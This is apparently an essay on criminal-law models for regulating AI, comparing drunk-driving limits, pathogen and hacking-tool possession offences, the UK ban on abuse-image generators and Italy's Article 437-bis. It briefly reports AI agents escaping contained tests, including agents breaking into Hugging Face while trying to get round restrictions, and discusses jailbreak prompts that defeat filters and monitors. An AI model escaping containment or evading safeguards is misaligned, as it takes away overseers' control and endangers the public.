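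Like Staples's rifle, an AI model is a common object with a feature its owner may never have seen. It can also become more capable without any change to the file, when someone discovers a better way to prompt it or connects it to new tools. Every existing copy then becomes more dangerous, and under the rule in *Deyemi*, the people holding those copies could become criminals without doing anything.

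Requiring prosecutors to prove knowledge, as *Staples* did for possession of an unregistered machine gun, protects people who did not know their model had a prohibited capability, but it also gives developers a reason not to test their models. A legislature could instead extend the offence to people who had reason to suspect the capability, or publish a list of banned models so that holders have fair notice.

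### Registered holders and dual-use tools

The United States uses a list for dangerous pathogens. Under 18 U.S.C. 175b, anyone who knowingly possesses a listed biological agent or toxin without the required registration faces up to five years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the person planned to hurt anyone. Registered laboratories may keep the same material, subject to security rules and background checks on their staff.

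An AI possession offence that relies on a regulator's list could fail if the statute points to the wrong list. In 2018 a federal judge dismissed a charge against William Gibbs, a Georgia man accused of possessing ricin, for this reason. The statute identified banned substances by referring to a list in the regulations, but regulators had since reorganised the lists, and the cross-reference no longer led to one that included ricin. Congress repaired the statute in 2019.

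Hacking tools need a different rule, because security professionals and criminals use the same programs, and there are too many programs and users to register. Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 therefore depends on the person's state of mind. It is an offence to make, adapt or supply a program intending that someone will use it for a computer crime, or to supply one believing that such use is likely. Obtaining a program is also an offence if the person intends to use it for such a crime or to pass it on for that purpose. Simply having the program is lawful. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

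Andrew Ashworth, an Oxford criminal law professor, argues in *The Unfairness of Risk-Based Possession Offences* (2011) that a person who has a dangerous thing normally has to make at least one more choice before he hurts someone with it, and he may never make that choice. Punishing him for possession treats him as though he already had. Ashworth finds this particularly hard to defend when the offence requires no bad intention and the sentence is long. British firearms law, for instance, combines strict liability with a five-year minimum sentence for some guns.

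This is a strong objection to jailing a student who uses a model for homework because it could also help somebody design a pathogen. The objection is weaker where the harm does not depend on the holder's choices. Anthrax can leak from a careful scientist's freezer, thieves can copy weights from a well-meaning company, and AI agents have already escaped tests that their developers believed were contained.

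Registration also answers part of the objection. A person who fails to register has already made the choice the state punishes him for, and could have avoided the offence by filling in a form. The penalty should then reflect that failure rather than everything he might have done with the model.

### Britain's ban on child abuse image generators

Britain has enacted a possession offence that covers AI models directly. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) inserts new offences into the Sexual Offences Act 2003 for England and Wales. It is an offence to make or adapt a thing for use in creating child sexual abuse images or facilitating their creation, or to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use.

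"Thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. This covers model weights and should also cover a small add-on file that changes what a model produces, or a website that runs the model for paying customers. The images include photographs, realistic fakes and some drawings. The maximum sentence is five years, and an offender sentenced to at least 12 months goes on the sex offenders register.

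The prosecution does not have to prove that the holder meant to create an image. A holder has a defence if he proves either that he did not know what he had and had no cause to suspect it, or that somebody sent him the generator unrequested and he did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Suppliers can also use the defence of ignorance, but people who make or adapt a generator cannot.

These are reverse burdens, so the defendant loses if the court cannot decide whom to believe. English courts sometimes weaken such burdens to protect the presumption of innocence. In *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004), the House of Lords upheld the burden on people who are drunk in charge of a car, who must prove that they were unlikely to drive it. In the same judgment, it weakened the burden on people accused of belonging to a banned terrorist organisation, so that they only had to produce some evidence for their defence.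 The maximum prison sentence was three months for being drunk in charge and ten years for membership. Under section 72 it is five years, so a court could either uphold these burdens or weaken them.

Internet companies have separate exemptions. A network that transmits a generator commits no offence if it did not start the transmission, choose the recipient or alter the content. A host that stores one for a user is exempt if it did not know what the file was when the user uploaded it and removed it promptly after finding out. Hosts can therefore keep the exemption without searching for generators, but they have a good reason to act on a report. There are also defences for criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and the communications regulator, Ofcom. The offence covers acts abroad by British companies, and directors can be personally liable.

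The larger problem was that developers could not legally check whether their models would produce abuse images, because creating or possessing the images was already a crime. The government explained this in November 2025 in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) and proposed powers to designate authorised testers, including AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online and gets them removed. It also promised a group of experts to design safeguards against leaks and look after the researchers' wellbeing.

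The Act now includes this permission. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes it as a power for the Secretary of State to let relevant organisations possess image generators for purposes such as testing the generators' capabilities. An independent researcher without authorisation could still argue that he was trying to prevent crime, but he would have to prove it.

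Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* may not be in force yet. According to the law firm DWF (2026), the Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026 and only certain provisions started on 29 June. Under section 255, the Secretary of State has to set the start date for section 72 by regulations, while authorities in Scotland and Northern Ireland choose the dates for their own versions. In late August, the official text still labelled all three versions "prospective". Anyone who wants to rely on the offence needs to check for a later commencement order.

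### Why general-purpose models seem to fall outside

The offence depends on what the thing was made or adapted for. A general image model that could produce abuse images if its filters failed therefore appears to fall outside the offence, because nobody built it for that purpose. The factsheet supports this reading. It describes the target as models that offenders have "optimised" and says the offence will not criminalise AI developers. But section 72 does not use the word "optimised", and a court would apply the wording of the section.

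Suppose someone strips every filter from a general model so that it never refuses a request, then posts it online. He knows that some people will use it to create abuse images. He has adapted the model, but for every use, and jurors could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as adapting it to create such images.

The purpose test keeps millions of ordinary users out of court, but it would miss most of the dangers people worry about in the most advanced models. The ability to help with pathogens or break into computers can come with general skill at biology and programming, without developers adapting the model for those purposes. Section 72 is therefore a poor precedent for dangerous general-purpose models, though it is a good one for tools that people build to commit crimes.

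Parliament did not extend the possession offence to every harmful image tool either. The government's summary of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists a ban on making, adapting, supplying or offering "nudification tools", which create fake nude pictures of real people, but does not mention possessing them. Prohibition law similarly treated bootleggers differently from their customers.

| Offence | Forbidden thing | What makes having it a crime | Maximum prison term |
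|---|---|---|---|
| Under-21 possession, Maryland | Alcohol | The holder's age | None |
| Unregistered pathogens, US | Listed agents and toxins | The lack of a registration | 5 years |
| Hacking tools, UK | Any program or data | The holder's intention when obtaining it | 2 years |
| Abuse image generators, UK | A thing made or adapted for creating the images | The purpose for which someone made or adapted it, unless the holder proves a defence | 5 years |

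### Naming the dangerous capability

For general-purpose models, a legislature could ban the capability itself. Katalina Hernández argues for this in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* (September 2025). Some campaigners want to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, and define it as whatever could lead to human extinction. Hernández points out that a rule based on that outcome could not take effect until extinction had happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it.

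She would instead ban the capabilities that make such an outcome possible, such as replicating without human help, acquiring resources at scale, and deceiving systematically. Liability would be strict, and the penalties would have to be more than fines that a company can treat as a business expense. If the definitions are imprecise, she expects AI companies to behave like multinationals that use lawful tax avoidance to get away with "maybe 80%" of what the law was meant to prevent.

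Hernández bases her approach on nuclear arms control, which uses thresholds such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. Plutonium weighs the same whoever weighs it, but the measured capability of an AI model depends on how hard the tester tries, with what tools and for how long. Two competent laboratories could test the same file and disagree about whether it exceeds the threshold, and therefore about whether its owner should go to prison.

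Strict liability makes this worse. Most of Hernández's precedents for it, such as European data protection fines and product liability, are civil. She also cites US export control, where the government can impose civil penalties without proving intent but must prove a wilful violation to secure a criminal conviction.

One solution would be to combine her named capabilities with the pathogen list. The statute would name the capabilities, and a regulator would test models and publish a list of those that had them. Holders would have, say, 60 days to register or delete a listed model, after which possessing it without registration would be an offence. They would not have to test anything, and the prosecution would have to prove only that the defendant knew which model he had.

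A list of models covered by the possession offence would need to include modified copies, because changing one number in the weights produces a technically different file. The list would miss models that nobody outside their developer has seen, so the law would need to separately require developers to test their models and report the results.

A list would do much less about weights that are already public. Police cannot destroy every copy of a file the way they can pour away a cellar of whisky, and any copy they miss can be used to make more. A ban would mostly affect hosting sites and legitimate businesses, which have lawyers and something to lose. The model would be harder to find, but a criminal who had kept a copy could still use it. The offence is much more useful before release, when only a few companies have the weights.

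### Counting chips instead

Regulators could also limit chips and training instead of measuring capability. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, propose a treaty that does this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until someone can build it safely.

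The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep a group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The chip limit is the possession offence in this scheme, and it fits the training limits reasonably well. An H100 can perform roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at low precision. Running at half speed, the largest lawful collection of 16 chips would take about a week to reach 10²² operations, where a run needs approval, and about two years to reach 10²⁴, where it is banned outright. The owner could therefore carry out a run that needed approval without being noticed, but could not break the ban quickly.

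The possession offence would be unusually easy to prove, because an inspector would have to find and count the chips rather than predict what a model might do. The drawback is that university laboratories and small firms with harmless plans would also have to move their chips into monitored facilities.

The training limit would also become less effective over time. Leahy and Alfour's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* cites an estimate that OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 may have cost around $43,000 to train, while an equivalent now costs about $73. Some of that fall comes from cheaper chips, which would not weaken a cap on operations, but better algorithms would let developers train more capable models under the same cap. Scher and colleagues accept this, so they would allow the parties to change the thresholds and also restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence.

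They also suggest a cap on training compute below what some developers have already used. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Because some weights can no longer be recalled, people could go on using existing models like this one, but nobody could lawfully train another on that scale.

In the United States, the restrictions on research would raise free speech issues under the First Amendment. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not weights, which are instructions to a machine. If the government classified AI research as secret, courts would treat this as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication, and presume it unconstitutional unless the government showed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public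 safety. Mark and Scher expect a licensing system for releasing models to be easier to defend in court.

The law on weights is unsettled. Mark and Scher rely partly on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a non-binding decision in which an appeals court protected the human-readable code of an encryption program but did not extend this protection to machine-readable code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but upheld an order against posting it online. A ban on holding certain weights therefore has a better chance of surviving than a ban on publishing papers about how to train them.

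Companies could also avoid a national chip limit by crossing a border, as young drinkers did when states set different drinking ages. Leahy and Alfour, who work at the campaign group ControlAI, oppose a US-only ban on new data centres partly for this reason. They think a country should ban superintelligence even if no other country does, but should restrict dual-use inputs such as chips only through agreements that take effect once enough countries have joined. Congress could withhold highway money from states that refused to raise the drinking age, but no government has similar leverage over both the United States and China.

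### Regulating use and leaving possession alone

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) argues against all of these rules. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded fast.ai, thinks governments should regulate how people use models, not how they develop them. He says a model is a mathematical function that does nothing until someone connects it to something. He also argues that a model is a general-purpose tool, like a pen or a computer, so nobody can guarantee that it is harmless. He would regulate high-risk applications and require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure.

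He also thinks limits on training are impossible to enforce, because people can pool gaming computers over the internet. In principle, 10,000 people who each contributed a fifth of the capacity of a top gaming card could reach 10²⁴ operations in about five weeks. None of them would have more than 16 H100s' worth of chips, so prosecutors would have to rely on the ban on training rather than the possession offence. But home internet connections would probably slow the training a great deal, and recruiting 10,000 people without the police noticing would be hard.

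Howard's claim that developing a model cannot cause harm is less convincing now that developers run their models as agents during testing. The Hugging Face break-in happened during one of these tests. Howard could fairly reply that running an agent is a use, but then much of development is also use, and his distinction between the two no longer protects that work from regulation.

His better argument is that licensing would concentrate power. If only licensed companies may hold full models, everyone else gets a restricted service, and the licensed companies and anyone who steals from them gain an enormous advantage. People who had stocked their cellars before Prohibition enjoyed a mild version of this advantage. A registration scheme could reduce the problem by admitting any university, charity or small firm that meets the security requirements. But those requirements are expensive, so the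 largest companies would still find it easiest to comply.

The dispute depends largely on what the police can do between possession and harm. The man drinking on his sofa endangers strangers mostly when he drives, which he has to do on a public road where an officer can stop him. Someone with a capable hacking model can attack a hospital from home. A would-be poisoner is somewhere in between, because he still needs materials and equipment, and suppliers can check who is buying. Rules on use should work reasonably well when there is a chance to intervene like this, but the case for restricting possession is much stronger when there isn't.

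### Choosing who may not have it

A legislature can also forbid possession only to certain people, as drinking-age laws do. The American pathogen statute bars restricted persons, including fugitives, people convicted of serious crimes and unlawful users of controlled drugs, from possessing listed agents, with a penalty of up to ten years in prison. Federal gun law has a similar list, part of which the Supreme Court limited in *United States v. Hemani* (2026).

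Ali Hemani lived with his parents near Dallas and had a steady job. In 2022 federal agents searched their house on suspicion of terrorism-related activity. Hemani handed over his gun, pointed out some marijuana and said he used it about every other day. More than six months later, the government charged him only with possessing a gun as an unlawful drug user. He faced up to 15 years in prison and a lifetime gun ban, although prosecutors did not claim that his drug use had ever made him dangerous.

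All nine justices agreed that this prosecution violated the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms. The government had to show that the ban resembled historical gun regulation, and it relied on old laws that let officials confine "habitual drunkards" or demand a bond for their good behaviour. Justice Gorsuch, writing for seven justices, found that these laws generally applied to people whose drinking left them unable to manage their affairs. Early Americans drank a great deal, and the laws did not cover people merely for drinking regularly. The laws also usually gave people a hearing first, whereas Hemani lost his right to a gun automatically.

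The Second Amendment probably does not protect AI models, so *Hemani* is not a direct obstacle to an AI possession offence. But a drafter could easily repeat Congress's mistakes. Congress borrowed its list of drugs from a public health statute, so the gun ban covered drugs that have little to do with violence. The Court's examples included a husband who takes his wife's sleeping pills. An AI law that barred everyone with a criminal record, or everyone from a particular country, would be similarly crude. A registration scheme could instead bar only applicants individually found to be dangerous, and let them appeal.

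Justice Thomas separately doubted whether Congress can ban the mere possession of guns under its power to regulate commerce between the states. No other justice joined him. The gun statute requires proof that the weapon has moved in interstate or foreign commerce, and a federal AI offence could include the same requirement for chips or weights.

The ruling is narrow. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes in *Supreme Court Rules Federal Gun Ban Unconstitutional as Applied to Marijuana User* that prosecutors may still be able to use the same provision if they prove that a particular defendant's drug use makes him dangerous. Congress could also write a narrower ban for users of a particularly dangerous drug. The Court also did not decide whether the government may disarm people while they are intoxicated. Such a rule would be much closer to the ban on drunk driving.

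## Drafting the impaired-operation offence

The ban on drunk driving depends on the driver's condition at the time. A man who lawfully drives his car on Saturday morning commits a crime if he drives it drunk that night. An AI version of the offence needs an equivalent condition, and courts need a way to recognise it.

### Two ways to convict a drunk driver

Most US states give prosecutors two ways to prove drunk driving. In California, they can prove that the driver was under the influence, meaning that alcohol had left him unable to drive with the caution of a sober person using ordinary care. The evidence is usually a police officer's description of weaving, slurred speech and poor balance, often with a blood or breath test. They can instead prove that his blood alcohol had reached the per se limit of 0.08%, however well he drove. They usually charge both, because a driver may be obviously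 unfit at 0.06%, while a practised drinker may look steady at 0.12%.

Blood tests began as evidence of impairment. Under a 1939 Indiana statute, a blood alcohol level of 0.15% was evidence that a driver was under the influence, but the driver could try to rebut it. Norway had gone further in 1936 by making it an offence to drive with a level above 0.05%, without requiring proof of impairment.

German courts set a conclusive blood-alcohol limit, although the statute contains no number. Section 316 of the Criminal Code requires only that the driver was unfit to drive. In 1990 the Federal Court of Justice held that every car driver at 1.1 per mille (0.11%) or more is unfit, and that evidence of good driving cannot rebut this. It reached the figure by taking 1.0 per mille from the scientific evidence and adding 0.1 for measurement error. Below 1.1, prosecutors need some other sign of unfitness,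 such as a mistake that a sober driver would not have made. A drafter can therefore choose whether to treat a number as ordinary evidence, as conclusive proof or as something in between.

The general blood alcohol limit is 0.08% in most US states and has been 0.05% in Utah since the end of 2018. Drivers of commercial vehicles face a limit of 0.04%. For drivers under 21, the limit is between zero and 0.02%, depending on the state.

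### The crash-risk curve

The evidence for these limits comes mostly from case-control studies. Researchers test drivers who have just crashed and drivers who were on similar roads at similar times but did not crash. If 10% of the crash drivers and 2% of the others were above a certain level, the odds ratio would be (10/90) ÷ (2/98), or about 5.4. Crashes are rare, so this is close to the relative risk, which is how many times more likely a driver above that level is to crash than one below it.

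The classic study took place in Grand Rapids, Michigan, in 1962 and 1963. Borkenstein and colleagues (1964), in *The Role of the Drinking Driver in Traffic Accidents*, compared 5,985 drivers who had crashed with 7,590 they stopped at places and times where crashes had happened before. Compared with a sober driver's, the risk of causing a crash was roughly double at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.06%, six or seven times as high at 0.10%, and about 25 times as high at 0.15%.

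Oddly, drivers in the study with blood alcohol levels between 0.01% and 0.04% crashed less often than sober drivers. Later researchers explained this by differences in drinking habits. Frequent drinkers crashed less than occasional drinkers at the same blood alcohol level, and they made up a larger share of the drivers with a little alcohol in their blood. When researchers compared people with similar drinking habits, crash risk rose with blood alcohol in each group.

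Two later studies matched drivers more carefully. Blomberg, Peck and colleagues (*Crash Risk of Alcohol Involved Driving*, 2005) studied 2,871 crashes in Long Beach, California, and Fort Lauderdale, Florida. A week after each crash, they returned to the same place at the same time of day and tested two drivers travelling in the same direction for every driver who had crashed. They sampled 4,919 crash drivers and 10,066 others. Drunk drivers were more likely to flee or refuse a test, so the researchers adjusted for the missing drivers using data from hit-and-run drivers whom the police had caught soon afterwards. This adjustment raised the estimates of crash risk.

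Lacey, Kelley-Baker and colleagues (2016) used a similar design for *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk*, with more than 3,000 drivers involved in crashes and 6,000 other drivers in Virginia Beach.

| Blood alcohol | Relative risk, Long Beach and Fort Lauderdale | Relative risk, Virginia Beach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 0.08% | 2.7 | About 4 |
| 0.15% | 22 | 12 |

The estimates at 0.15% depend on a few very drunk drivers who had not crashed, so their differences are unsurprising. In all the studies, risk rises slowly at first and then steeply, with no sudden jump at 0.08%. Legislatures therefore have to choose where to set the limit, and whether lowering it saves lives is a separate question.

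Most of the crashes in these studies were minor. The risk of a fatal crash rises more steeply with blood alcohol, especially for young drivers. Zador, Krawchuk and Voas (2000) compared American drivers killed in single-vehicle crashes with drivers tested in a national roadside survey. At blood alcohol levels between 0.08% and 0.10%, the risk of dying in such a crash was about 11 times the sober risk for drivers aged 35 or over, but about 52 times for men aged 16 to 20. This is a good reason to give young drivers a lower limit.

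### Why cannabis limits misfire

Some states tried to copy the alcohol rule for cannabis. Washington made it an offence to drive with 5 nanograms or more of THC, the main intoxicating ingredient, per millilitre of blood. Colorado chose the same figure, but there the jury may infer impairment from it and is not required to.

Cannabis impairs driving. Marcotte, Umlauf and colleagues (2022), in *Driving Performance and Cannabis Users' Perception of Safety*, gave 191 regular users a cigarette with a high, moderate or negligible THC content and tested them in a driving simulator. Those who had smoked THC drove worse both 30 minutes and an hour and a half later, but the difference had gone by about four and a half hours. The amount of THC in smokers' blood did not correlate with how badly they drove.

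This is because THC moves from the blood into the brain and fat within minutes, so the blood level can fall most of the way from its peak while the smoker is still badly impaired. THC then seeps from the fat back into the blood for a long time. Bergamaschi and colleagues (2013) kept 30 daily cannabis smokers on a locked research ward, where they could not smoke, and took their blood every day. Two of the five men who stayed for 30 days still had detectable THC in their blood at the end.

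A THC limit can therefore miss somebody who smoked an hour before the blood test and convict a heavy user who hasn't smoked for days, particularly in states where any detectable amount is enough. Logan, Kacinko and Beirness (2016) looked for a better threshold in the records of 602 arrested drivers who had THC and no other drug in their blood. Drivers above 5 nanograms did about as badly on the police's sobriety tests as drivers below it. They concluded that there was no scientific basis for any particular threshold.

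The link with crashes is also weak. In Virginia Beach, drivers with THC in their blood were 25% more likely to crash, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and alcohol. Rogeberg and Elvik (2016) pooled many studies and estimated that crash risk rose by roughly 20% to 40%, about as much as it rose at a blood alcohol level of 0.05% in Long Beach and Fort Lauderdale.

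Courts may uphold a limit like this anyway, so drafters should not assume that a judge will strike down a poorly chosen one. In *State v. Fraser* (2022), Washington's Supreme Court accepted that THC levels do not track impairment as alcohol levels do. It still found the limit reasonable, partly because the limit could discourage people from driving soon after using cannabis.

### What a usable limit needs

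Alcohol works better because police can measure it quickly, because the measurement has a known relationship with crashing, and because a drinker can tell roughly when he is getting close. Drafters tend to neglect the last of these. In 1932 the Swedish chemist Erik Widmark published a formula for estimating blood alcohol:

*blood alcohol = A ÷ (r × W) − b × t*

Here *A* is the alcohol drunk and *W* is body weight, both in grams. The factor *r* is about 0.68 for men and 0.55 for women and allows for the parts of the body that absorb little alcohol. The body removes alcohol at a rate *b* of about 0.015 percentage points an hour, and *t* is the number of hours since drinking began.

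An American standard drink contains 14 grams of alcohol. A man who weighs 80 kg and has four drinks in two hours will reach about 0.07%, and a fifth drink would take him to about 0.10%. Drinkers rarely calculate this, but they know when they have had five drinks. In *Burg v. Municipal Court* (1983), a driver argued that nobody can feel the difference between a lawful level and an unlawful one. California's Supreme Court replied, in effect, that anyone who has drunk enough to be near the limit knows he is taking a chance.

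Cannabis users have no such guide. In the simulator study, more smokers were willing to drive after 90 minutes than after 30, although their driving had barely improved. If people cannot tell when they are approaching a criminal limit, punishing them for exceeding it will do little to change their behaviour.

### Safe drivers over the limit

Even with a good limit, courts will convict some people who were safe to drive. Douglas Husak, a legal philosopher at Rutgers University, has pressed this objection for decades. In *Is Drunk Driving a Serious Offense?* (1994), he argued that the ordinary drunk driver creates much less risk than the public assumes and doesn't deserve to be treated as a serious criminal. In *Overcriminalization* (2008), he argued more generally that the state should not punish people for creating a risk unless the risk is substantial and they are to blame for it.

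The crash figures partly support him. The Long Beach and Fort Lauderdale estimate is that crash risk is 38% higher at 0.05%, where Utah's offence begins, than at zero. Teenage drivers in the United States, most of whom are sober, have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as drivers aged 20 or over. So an experienced 45-year-old driver who has had two glasses of wine may well be safer than his sober 17-year-old son, but in Utah only the father risks arrest.

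The usual reply is that a numerical limit makes the law certain and the offence easy to prove. If the rule were "do not drive when you are unsafe", each driver would have to judge his own fitness after drinking had impaired his judgement. Trials would also depend on an officer's opinion, and a confident defendant with a good lawyer would do better than a nervous defendant without one. Antony Duff, another legal philosopher, adds that a driver who trusts his own ability instead of following the common limit is claiming a privilege he would not want strangers to have.

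Ease of proof doesn't justify an offence by itself, since a legislature could make any offence easier to prove by leaving out the part that matters. It is a reasonable argument for the alcohol limit because the number is closely related to the danger, obeying it costs little more than a taxi fare, and the penalty for a first offence without a crash is usually modest. The argument weakens as the number becomes a worse proxy for danger, compliance becomes more burdensome, or the sentence gets longer. With AI, compliance could mean delaying a product that helps millions of people, so the number needs to be closely related to the danger.

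### Defining impairment for AI

A drunk driver lacks the capacity to control something dangerous. With AI, the danger comes from the model's capability, and its safeguards provide the control. By this analogy, a model is impaired when its capability is above a stated level and its safeguards are below what that level requires.

The offence should require both a dangerous capability and inadequate safeguards. A model that can break into power stations is no great danger if its safeguards reliably stop it, and a model that can only write poetry does not need safeguards. Alcohol law does something similar by setting stricter limits for vehicles that can do more damage. German courts treat a cyclist as unfit at 1.6 per mille (0.16%) but a car driver at 1.1, and the US limit for commercial drivers is half the usual one.

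An offence could read roughly as follows:

> A person commits an offence if he operates an AI model that has a capability listed in the schedule, the safeguards in place fail more often than the schedule allows for that capability, and he knew or ought to have known this.

"Operates" would mean running the model or letting other people run it. Storing the weights on a disk would not count, though it may be a possession offence. Running the model inside a company would count, because an agent can do damage before any customer has used it.

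Reckless endangerment requires awareness of the risk, which gives developers a reason not to test. The words "ought to have known" remove that reason. German law punishes negligent as well as intentional drunk driving, so a driver cannot avoid liability by not counting his drinks. Likewise, a developer running an untested model could not avoid liability if a reasonable developer would have tested it.

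The definition also answers some of Husak's objection. Suppose a laboratory's model has weak filters but runs on an isolated computer that only three vetted scientists can use. Under a rule based only on filters, the laboratory would be guilty, although hardly anyone is in danger. If safeguards include isolation and access restrictions, the laboratory may well be within the limit. It would exceed the limit if it connected the same model to the internet and opened it to the public.

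### How often safeguards may fail

The schedule needs numbers. One way to derive them is to decide how much harm the public should tolerate from one model in a year, and work backwards. Suppose that there are *A* attempts a year to do something dangerous with the model, and that the safeguards fail to stop a fraction *f* of them. Each failure has a probability *p* of leading to a fatal event, which kills *H* people on average. The expected number of deaths is:

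*deaths per year = A × f × p × H*

If the legislature will tolerate *D* deaths a year, the greatest failure rate it can allow is:

*f = D ÷ (A × p × H)*

The table below sets *D* at one death a year. All the other inputs are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Capability | Attempts a year | Chance that a failure is fatal | Deaths if it is | Greatest failure rate allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
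| Level 1: helps an ordinary criminal to plan a robbery or stalk someone | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 10% |
| Level 2: breaks into hospital or power-grid systems without expert help | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1% |
| Level 3: guides a novice through making a pathogen that causes an epidemic | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

The allowed failure rate falls by a factor of 100,000 between the lowest and highest levels, even though far fewer people attempt the worst things. A single failure rate for all models would therefore not work. A rate of 0.1%, for example, would be needlessly strict for Level 1 but allow an expected 1,000 deaths a year at Level 3.

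Once the schedule exists, a court needs to decide only which level the model had reached and how often the safeguards failed, without repeating the calculation. Similarly, the legislature set a blood-alcohol limit of 0.08% so that juries would not have to estimate each defendant's crash risk.

Aircraft regulators already set limits this way. Under US and European guidance for large passenger aircraft, a major failure should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million, and a catastrophic one once in a billion. Manufacturers check this by testing the parts and calculating the chance that several independent systems fail together, rather than by flying an aircraft for a billion hours.

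An AI developer could use redundant safeguards, much as aircraft use redundant hydraulic systems. If a dangerous request has to get past three independent safeguards and each fails once in 100 attempts, all three will fail about once in a million. But nobody is usually trying to make an aircraft's hydraulic systems fail together, while a criminal who finds a prompt that makes the model misbehave can look for wording that also gets past the filter and the monitor. The combined failure rate may then be close to that of one safeguard.

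Someone who finds a prompt that defeats the safeguards can also post it online. The safeguards might then fail every time for anyone who copies it, even though a test the week before showed a failure rate of one in a million. A driver's blood alcohol level does not change because of something a stranger publishes. The schedule would therefore have to count attempts by skilled people to defeat the safeguards, and the limit would have to apply continuously, not only on the day of release. A developer that learned of a working method would have to block it or stop running the model.

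The model itself may make the attempt without a criminal's instructions, as the OpenAI agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. Their attempts to get round their restrictions should count towards *A*, and any that the safeguards miss should count as failures.

This offence would share a strength of the alcohol limit, because its number relates directly to expected harm. The number is much harder to measure, though, and today's evaluations are not reliable enough to settle guilt at Level 3. A legislature could start with Levels 1 and 2 and require a licence for anything at Level 3 until evaluations improve.

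### Italy's offence of missing safeguards

Italy has enacted something close to an impaired-operation offence for AI. NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reports that Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026 added Article 437-bis to the criminal code. The government published the decree on 15 September, and it took effect on 30 September.

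The prosecution has to prove several things. Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, sets them out from the draft that the government sent to parliament:

- The defendant was designing, training, producing, marketing or professionally using a high-risk AI system.
- He failed to adopt technical safety measures suitable for preventing malfunctions or alterations in how the system worked, or failed to adopt the necessary human oversight.
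- This created a concrete danger to somebody's life or safety, to public safety or to the security of the state.
- He acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

A separate offence covers tampering with a high-risk system, the equivalent of cutting somebody else's brake cables. The government's explanatory report, in Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), describes the offence as aimed at outsiders who have no lawful control over the system. The government argued that it would be illogical to punish an operator who leaves out a safeguard but not an outsider who actively interferes.

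The penalties seem to have changed between the draft and the published decree:

| Conduct | Danger to | Prison term in the June draft | Prison term as NT+ Diritto reports the decree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing safeguards | An individual's life or safety | 1–5 years | 1–5 years |
| Missing safeguards | Public safety | 2–8 years | 1–5 years |
| Missing safeguards | State security | 2–8 years | 2–8 years |
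| Tampering | An individual's life or safety | 2–6 years | 2–6 years |
| Tampering | Public safety | 3–10 years | 2–6 years |
| Tampering | State security | 3–10 years | 3–10 years |

Either the government moved public safety to the lower tier or the newspaper simplified the text, so a drafter who wants to copy the tiers should check the official version. The draft reduced the sentence by between a sixth and a third when safeguards were missing through gross negligence. Rinaldini adds that the government changed the text in August to deal separately with professional users who intentionally leave out human oversight.

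Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. A manager knows that a nurse is supposed to check the rankings but removes the nurse to save money. The system puts a man with a heart attack at the bottom of the list, and he survives only because a passing doctor notices his colour. The manager has probably committed the offence. If the system had happened to rank every patient sensibly, prosecutors would struggle to prove a concrete danger.

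This makes Article 437-bis more like section 315c of the German code, which requires a near-accident, than like a blood alcohol limit. Italy had another model in the neighbouring Article 437, on workplace safety, which punishes people who leave out or remove equipment meant to prevent accidents. Its text does not require proof that anyone came close to being hurt. The government acknowledges the resemblance between the two articles in its report, but parliament had told it to require concrete danger for AI.

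The offence also has no numerical threshold. Il Sole 24 Ore's *AI*, an account of the draft, explains that the judge must assess whether the missing measures would have been adequate and how serious the negligence was. Possible indicators include what the defendant was doing with the system, how much testing there had been and how new the technology was. A court therefore has to work out what a careful operator would have done, as a jury does in a drink-driving case without a blood test.

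Limiting the negligent form to gross negligence gives operators some protection. The government borrowed this limit from Italian law on medical malpractice. It wanted to punish glaring carelessness without turning every departure from a technical standard into a crime, since the standards overlap and change quickly. Rinaldini still worries that courts could read the negligence provision so broadly that it becomes strict liability in practice.

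Industry observers in Decode39's *AI, Italy goes criminal* make a related complaint that companies could face prosecution before the technical standards under the EU's AI Act are settled. According to noze's *Italian AI Act decrees* (2026), an EU regulation of July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into products. An operator prosecuted before then could argue that the law did not yet require the measure he left out. Prosecutors might answer that the criminal code created its own duty. A blood alcohol limit avoids this sort of argument because it does not depend on another statute to define the driver's duty.

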